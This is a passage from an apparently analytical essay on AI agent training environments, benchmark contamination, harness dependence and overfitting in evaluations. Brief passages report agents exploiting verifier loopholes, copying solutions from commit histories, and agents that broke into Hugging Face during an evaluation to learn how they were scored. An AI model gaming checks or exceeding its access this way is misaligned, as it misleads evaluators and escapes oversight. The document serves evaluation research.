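The first of the study's three main limits is that every model imitated GLM-5.2. Running reinforcement learning on every mix of data would have been too expensive, so we don't know whether the same mix is best for a model that learns from its own attempts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) objected that reinforcement learning has no well-established public scaling trend like the one for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. SynthAPI's formula does not provide one. The closest evidence among generated environments may be Endless Terminals, a set of 3,255 command-line tasks that Liu and colleagues describe. On these tasks, ordinary PPO produced larger gains as the number of environments grew, and the gains carried over to Terminal Bench 2.0.

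The second limit is that the formula comes from one generator. Szot and colleagues repeated only the comparison of application counts on another dataset, SimSAT. With 128 to 512 tasks, fewer applications again worked better, but with 1,024 tasks, 32 applications worked better than 16. These results support the main pattern, but they don't cover databases or distractors.

The third is that SynthAPI has no simulated user. Every request is complete and unambiguous, so the study cannot show what mix of data would teach an agent to ask which mug Dana meant. The study also didn't vary the harness, which *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as another kind of variety, alongside tasks and environments.

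The study weakens one part of the argument for environments. Models trained on SynthAPI's full dataset made large gains on AppWorld's harder tasks without practising in AppWorld or learning from their own errors. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 52 percentage points. The larger but older model trained with LOOP, which did practise in AppWorld and learn from its errors, gained 25. The starting models and amounts of data differ too much for a fair comparison, but imitation can clearly produce large gains when the demonstrations are good and varied.

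### Where the content comes from

Calling the environment a producer of data can obscure where the content came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro generated SynthAPI's applications and tasks, and GLM-5.2 generated its trajectories, so much of what the smaller models learned was already in larger models.

The environment runs the calls and rejects the attempts that fail, so the accepted trajectories are more reliable than what GLM-5.2 would have written without feedback. But running a program cannot correct false assumptions about the world that are built into it. If Gemini wrote a shop environment on the false assumption that shops never refund to gift cards, every check would enforce the mistake. A proof checker does not have this problem, because its rules define what counts as a proof. Silver and Sutton similarly write that an agent that learns only from human thought, without contact with the real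 world, becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

This matters less when the aim is to bring a small model closer to a large one. To go further, developers need information from outside the models, such as real services, expert-written tasks or documents. Liu and colleagues mention WebScale-RL, which builds training environments from web content. LOOP is a partial counterexample to the idea that a model can learn only what stronger models know. People wrote AppWorld's tasks and tests, and a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from its own attempts at them outperformed o1, a much larger model.

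### Why train each skill separately?

Companies now build separate environments to teach models to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel, while people do not need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel's main criticism is that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-like AI is not close if they won't. He cites Beren Millidge's observation that benchmark progress partly reflects billions of dollars paid to experts for questions and answers aimed at the abilities the benchmarks test.

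In a 2026 interview, Patel put a similar objection to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Loosely paraphrasing Sutton, he said that a system with the core of human learning would not need custom environments for Excel and PowerPoint. If the paraphrase is right, Sutton, one of the best-known advocates of learning from experience, thinks building such environments is the wrong approach. Amodei replied that there was "a genuine puzzle here, but it may not matter". According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he also said that models already generalize a good deal. The commentary itself adds that reinforcement learning with more data clearly works and learning on the fly does not.

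Another reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model relearn it for each user. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says that most jobs depend on skills specific to a company. A model that learned in training how returns usually work still wouldn't know that a particular shop always asks for a photo of a broken mug, unless someone had built that rule into an environment.

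The experiments give each side some support. After LOOP training, the model more than doubled its success on AppWorld's harder tasks, which include unfamiliar applications. SynthAPI's tasks each use a single application, yet training on them also helped with AppWorld tasks that combine several. So these models clearly learned more than a list of separate procedures. But SynthAPI's models kept improving as the number of applications rose from 8 to 64, with thousands of tasks, whereas a person who had mastered eight such applications would probably find the ninth easy. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but do not transfer as well to other abilities.

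### What environments cost, and whether they set the pace

Barber and Denain's interviews from early 2026 give the most detailed public prices. Besides the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, they include:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| An especially complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A contract with a laboratory | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | four to five times the ordinary price |

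At the usual prices, paying people to write SynthAPI's 458,752 tasks would exceed an ordinary research budget. Even at $200 each, the tasks would cost about $92 million. Generated material often costs around a dollar per application or task, but it may not be as good as what laboratories buy. Founders told Barber and Denain that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, and that quality control limited growth.

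Estimates of the computing cost of training on a task vary widely. Mechanize's figure is $2,400, while an estimate on Redwood Research's blog is $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. One commenter thought the blog's estimate was 10 or 100 times too low. The cost depends heavily on how long the attempts are and how many times the developer reuses the task.

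An environment may also lose its value quickly. In *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, andersonbcdefg argues that once models have a skill, they can supply unlimited cheap data for teaching it, so the environments that taught it become nearly worthless. This is a problem for companies that sell environments. For a laboratory, it means the expensive part is always teaching the next skill, because no model can yet write good tasks or demonstrations for it.

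These costs bear on the argument's last step, that environments set the pace of progress. Barber and Denain call the production of environments a key bottleneck, and cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. But they also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. These figures do not show whether environments are the bottleneck, because the scarcest input can still account for a small share of spending.

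In LOOP's results, reinforcement-learning methods trained on the same 72 tasks scored between 50.8% and 71.3% on AppWorld's normal tests, so the choice of algorithm alone made a difference of about 20 points. This is a reason for caution about the growing consensus, reported by Liu and colleagues, that the next gains will come from better environments rather than better algorithms.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* predicts that better environments will drive a substantial part of progress without pushing it above its existing trend. It argues that the trend is already the sum of many advances that each looked exceptional to the people working on them.

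## When the training environment is also the test

Suppose a developer puts the simulated shop in a container, together with Dana's request and its verifier, and runs an agent on it once. The agent returns the red mug, refunds $12 to a gift card and gets a score of 1. The attempt is training if a training program uses this score to update the model's weights, and a test if the developer only reports it. The container, task, verifier and text the agent sees are the same in both cases.

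A developer can also use the score to decide which version of a model to keep. This doesn't change any weights, but it still makes the winning score too high. Suppose ten versions each have a true pass rate of 50%. On a test of 100 tasks, chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the best of the ten would score about 58% on average. To get a fair result, the developer has to test the chosen version on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

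### One environment, three uses

Barber and Denain list three uses of an environment: reinforcement learning, benchmarking, and supervised fine-tuning on successful trajectories. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. The companies that sell environments often don't know how their customers use them. A laboratory that buys tasks for a benchmark may therefore not be able to find out whether another company's model has trained on them, unless the contract is exclusive.

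In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* announced a common interface to 23 existing collections of tasks. Together they contain roughly 365,000 tasks, of which about 198,000 are software tasks, 137,600 are search tasks and 28,600 are command-line tasks. Most of the collections are training data, but some are well-known benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2 (89 tasks). A developer can start any of the collections with the same command.

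Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1* describes the software behind this interface. The software separates the tasks and their scoring from the harness and from the runtime, and it uses the same configuration for testing and training. In a test, it relays the harness's requests and the model's replies unchanged. The main difference in training is that it also records each token and its probability, which are needed to update the model. In one published example, GLM-4.5-Air is trained on the Scale-SWE collection and tested on SWE-bench Verified.

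When training and testing share an environment, a benchmark can test whole pieces of work, because the tools, databases and sandboxes already exist. Developers can also diagnose failures quickly, since testing produces the same kind of trajectory as training. In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared 100 test trajectories from before reinforcement learning with 100 from after it. General shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of the model's calls as it switched to tools made for each service. The model was still worst at recovering from failed commands, which they suggest may need its own training data.

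Repairs also spread further. Prime Intellect ran reference solutions in fresh sandboxes, retrying failures up to ten times, and checked that the tests failed when nobody had changed the code. It then published cleaned versions of several collections, along with lists of what it had removed:

| Collection | Original tasks | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 |
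| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 |

Everyone who trains or tests models on these collections shares the benefits of the work put into them, as well as any faults. If a collection's verifier has a loophole, a model can learn to use it in training and then get credit for it in the test. It is also easier to train on a benchmark by mistake when it differs from a training set only by a name in a configuration file.

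### Five things to hold out

Developers usually call a test "held-out" if its tasks were not in the training data. They can also hold out the applications, the domain, the harness or the verifier:

| Held out | Example for an agent trained in the shop | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Task | new customers with new orders | the agent has not merely memorized Dana's order |
| Application and tools | a travel agency with its own database and tools | it can work from unfamiliar tool descriptions |
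| Domain | repairing a program | habits such as checking before acting extend beyond customer service |
| Harness | the same shop, with different prompts and a different way of shortening the context | its skill does not depend on one format |
| Verifier | an experienced shop assistant reviews the results | it learned to do the work, and not just to satisfy one program |

These are separate choices, so a test in a new domain may still use the old harness. Success in one respect is weak evidence of success in the others. For example, an agent might handle any customer of the shop but fail if someone renames `create_return`.

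New tasks are the easiest thing to hold out for testing, but they provide the weakest evidence of general skill because they can be nearly identical to the training tasks. For example, a generator could produce a thousand new customers who all want to return one of two mugs. New applications are a better test, so SynthAPI's results on outside benchmarks are more informative than those on its own applications.

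Whether a domain is new is a matter of degree. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, measure it by sorting the tasks in two collections into categories and comparing the proportions:

D = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

Here p(z) and q(z) are the shares of tasks in category z in the two collections. If 80% of the shop's training tasks were returns and 20% were cancellations, while a test had half of each, the distance would be ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the collections have no category in common. But the result depends on the choice of categories. If "customer service" were a single category, the distance between the shop and the travel agency would be 0.

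Developers seldom test an agent with a different verifier from the one used in training, although a fault shared by training and test can make every other precaution useless. If the shop's verifier checks only for a gift-card refund in both, an agent that always returns the whole order could score 100% on thousands of new customers. In the digit-replacement experiment by Moya and colleagues, the training verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but a full check showed that only 2.2% were correct.

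Agents may also look for the scoring rule. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (August 2026) found that agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### The contamination of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or solutions appeared in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 public Python projects, whose code and release notes are widely available online. A model can therefore learn the solutions in pretraining, even if nobody uses the benchmark as a training environment.

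In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a search for signs that models had been trained on the benchmark's tasks. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, trying different prompts to get them to reveal details they could have learned only in training. GPT-5 had access to the correct patch, so another model checked that its prompts had not revealed too much.

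Each of the three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Gemini wrote out the new rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers of the change, when given only the task's identifier. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word.

Contamination also makes faulty tests harder to notice. One task's tests require an `edit_only` parameter that isn't explicitly requested in the bug report. An agent working only from the report would have little reason to add it. GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling, in its written reasoning, that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. It also solved 30 other tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6 percentage points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from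 74.9% to 80.9%.

The probes show that models remember some tasks, but they don't measure how much this raises scores, so they don't establish that contamination caused the whole rise. OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create, and advised other developers to do the same.

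OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because its probes had found fewer and milder leaks there. Less than five months later, in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed some broken ones too. It could have done so through overly loose tests, lucky guesses or memory.

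Solutions can also leak through the test environment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. To prevent this, the developer has to remove the later changes from the container, because a model can copy them even if the benchmark was not in its training data.

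Others still use SWE-bench Verified, with warnings. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives results for the 484 tasks that Epoch AI could validate on its own systems. Using the benchmark is reasonable for some purposes. When developers compare GLM-4.5-Air before and after training on other tasks, both versions share the same pretraining, so contamination can't easily explain the difference in scores. Contamination is a bigger problem when comparing models from different companies, which may have been trained on different amounts of the benchmark.

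To reduce the risk, OpenAI suggests protecting published tasks with passwords and adding canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it. SWE-rebench V2 keeps collecting new tasks from recent changes to public software, but its newest tasks are safe only for models trained before those changes. Privately written tasks stay secret for longer but cost more.

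### Trained in one harness, tested in another

The harness affects a model's score even without any training. Xia and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved 65.5% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software benchmark, with a simple harness called Mini-SWE, but only 55.8% with Qwen Code, the harness made for Qwen models.

Training makes the question more complicated, because a model can become dependent on the format it trained with, as Nie and colleagues found with shortened prompts. To measure this effect across whole harnesses, Yu and colleagues trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model on the same everyday office tasks. One copy used only ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness. The other also used OpenClaw and Codex, which are more elaborate. These are their success rates on a separate benchmark, ClawEval:

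| Harnesses used in training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw alone raised the score by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, while training in all three harnesses raised it by 9.5 and 20.3 points. In ZeroClaw itself, the copy trained in all three scored only 2.5 points higher than the copy trained there alone, so a test in ZeroClaw alone would make the two look almost equally good.

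*CoTrace* (2026) reports a larger loss. Its method alternates between improving the harness and training the model, Qwen3.5-9B, on command-line tasks from the Tmax collection. On 102 test tasks, the number solved rose from 78 to 88 with supervised fine-tuning and from 78 to 90 with reinforcement learning. The researchers then put the trained models back into the original harness and tested them on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The untrained model solved 18.7 tasks on average, and the fine-tuned model solved 18.3. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved about one more than the untrained model, a difference within the variation between runs.

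The harness doesn't fully explain this. New weights accounted for only six of the ten extra Tmax tasks solved after fine-tuning, and seven of the twelve solved after reinforcement learning. The rest came from the improved harness, so they could not carry over to the original one. The researchers had also used the 102 tasks to decide which changes to keep, which would make the gains look somewhat larger than they were. The benchmark also changed along with the harness. On the Tmax tasks, the first round of fine-tuning added four solved tasks in each harness, old and new, so that part of the gain didn't depend on the harness.

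A comparison on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software bugs, isolates the harness better. Each row of the table shows one set of weights in two harnesses:

| Model | Solved in mini-swe-agent | Solved in the harness chosen for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% |

In the unfamiliar harness, the fine-tuned model often failed to submit a patch, so it seemed to have become much worse at repairing software. It ended 155 attempts without a patch, compared with 64 in its own harness. It did slightly worse than the untrained model even in its own harness, so the change of harness explains most of the decline but not all of it. The model trained by reinforcement learning did best in both harnesses.

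### When the tools change their names

An agent may also have to use new versions of tools it already knows. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, studied this in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks. They trained models with 13 tools and then tested them on the same kinds of task with two changed sets:

| Tool set | How the agent goes to a drawer |
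|---|---|
| Training | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| Regrouped into five tools | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

The prompt always described the current tools, so it gave the agent all the information it needed. Models trained with a sparse harness, which gave each tool a one-line description, coped with the new names but not with the regrouping. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with GRPO completed only 2.7% of tasks with the regrouped tools, compared with 13.5% for the same model without any training.

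Kim and colleagues looked more closely at models trained with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also assigns credit to single steps. They compared three harnesses that gave the agent different amounts of help:

| Help from the harness | Fall in success after regrouping | Calls in an invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| One-line tool descriptions | 47.8 points | 81.2% |
| The same, plus a list of tools usable at each step | 45.2 points | 75.1% |
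| Full descriptions, the list, and the object the agent is carrying | 17.3 points | 4.3% |

Many of the invalid calls named tools that had never existed, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`. These models had apparently learned the rough form of a call and stopped using the tool descriptions. Richer descriptions in training may have led models to keep using them.

The richest harness also helped models with kinds of task they hadn't trained on. With the sparse harness, models trained only on putting away two objects completed none of the tasks that involved cooling something, compared with 51.4% with the richest harness. Adding the better harness only after training was much less effective than training with it. With GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model that got the harness after training scored 22.5 points lower than one trained with it from the start.

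Part of the help is artificial, because the list of usable tools comes from the simulator's hidden state, and a real service might not provide one. The models were also small and dated from 2024, and larger ones may follow a changed description more closely. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in WebShop, so it is not limited to ALFWorld. For the shop, an easy test would be to combine `create_return` and `issue_refund` into one tool and see whether a trained agent can still help Dana.

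### Fitting the harness to the test

Developers can overfit to a benchmark without training the model at all. In harness evolution, a language model reads the records of an agent's attempts and rewrites the prompts, tools and code around it, then keeps the version with the highest score. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the resulting improvement into three parts:

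ΔS = O + T + G

- O is overfitting: the points lost when someone removes the benchmark-specific shortcuts from the new harness.
- T is extra computation: the points the old harness gains if it may use as much computation as the new one.
- G is what remains, and therefore the most that could be a general improvement.

In one case, a new harness raised a small Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 27.1 percentage points. Overfitting accounted for 23% of the gain and extra computation for another 23%, which leaves at most 14.6 points of general improvement. Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and method with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%.

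In the most extreme example, a harness for a very small model reached 100% on the ALFWorld tasks used to tune it. The harness contained a table of 47 objects and their likely locations, and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning, and it never called the language model. Testing on new ALFWorld tasks might not reveal this hard-coding, because they follow the same templates as the old ones.

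The problem becomes visible on a different benchmark. Xia and colleagues used an existing method, Meta-Harness, to tune a harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and then tested it on DeepSWE with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The score fell from 73.2% to 69.0%. The change in a score depends on how many failures the new harness repairs and how many successes it spoils:

Δ = (1 − p₀)r − p₀q

Here p₀ is the original success rate, r is the share of failures that become successes, and q is the share of successes that become failures. The tuned harness turned 47% of failures into successes and 23% of successes into failures. This lowered the overall success rate because the agent already succeeded on 73% of tasks and had many more successes to lose than failures to fix. To break even, the harness could have turned no more than about 17% of successes into failures.

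Xia and colleagues' own method raised the score to 76.4%. It writes advice that applies only in certain situations and rejects advice that depends on the solution to one task. So a harness can improve in ways that carry over to other tasks, but you can't tell whether it has from its score on the tasks used to tune it.

### The circle in judging environments

Developers usually judge an environment by training an agent in it and testing the agent on a benchmark. Szot and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Song and colleagues all did this with their generated applications. But the benchmark is an environment too, with its own tasks, harness and verifier, so its quality is also in question. Developers trust a benchmark partly because models they consider strong do well on it, and that judgment of the models is itself based partly on benchmark scores.

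Suppose a laboratory is choosing between two simulated shops for training agents. The first uses the same tool format as the benchmark and, like the benchmark, doesn't check for unwanted changes. The second has unfamiliar tools and a stricter verifier, and agents trained in it learn more about handling returns. Agents trained in the first may well score higher on the benchmark. If the laboratory then buys more environments like the first, its next models will fit the benchmark even better, and the rising scores will make its choice look right.

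Testing in a different harness can also make training data look worse than it is. In mini-swe-agent, the model fine-tuned on *CoTrace*'s data scored 10 points lower on software repair than the untrained model. In the model's own harness, the two scores differed by 2.3 points. A developer who saw only the first result might throw away the data, even though its main defect was that it suited a different harness.

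A recent commercial result shows how hard such scores are to interpret. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that the company and NVIDIA built 2,500 tasks based on office workflows and used them to train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. After about 11 hours of training, the model's score on the public part of AutomationBench-AA, a test of such workflows, had risen from 34.0% to 57.7%. The model must have learned something to gain that much so quickly, but some of the gain may be specific to this benchmark, because anyone who writes training tasks can study the public part of a benchmark first, even without copying it. A similar gain on a benchmark from another maker, with a different harness and verifier, would be better evidence of general skill.

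Some checks avoid this circularity because they need no benchmark. Developers can run reference solutions, look for tasks that are marked as solved when the agent does nothing, and have people review a sample of verdicts. The share of tasks that pass these checks measures quality directly, and by this measure Multi-SWE was much worse than R2E-Gym. The checks can still miss tests that reject correct solutions that differ from the reference, and a collection could pass every check but teach a model nothing because all its tasks are too easy.

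Better experiments can further reduce the circularity of testing agents in the environment that trained them. A developer could train copies of one model for the same amount of time in different environments, then test them on several benchmarks, changing the tools, the harness and the verifier one at a time. If one environment's advantage disappears when only the verifier changes, its agents probably learned to satisfy the original verifier. If it disappears when only the harness changes, they may have learned to apply the skill only in one format.

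To get out of the circle completely, developers need a judgement that doesn't come from another automatic environment. OpenAI gives the example of GDPval, a benchmark in which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. The shop's equivalent would be to let agents from both training environments handle real requests under supervision, and count how many customers get the right refund. This is slow and expensive, but a developer would not have to do it for every environment. If the agents that do best with real customers also score highest on a benchmark, developers can use the benchmark in place of the customer test until they start training for it.
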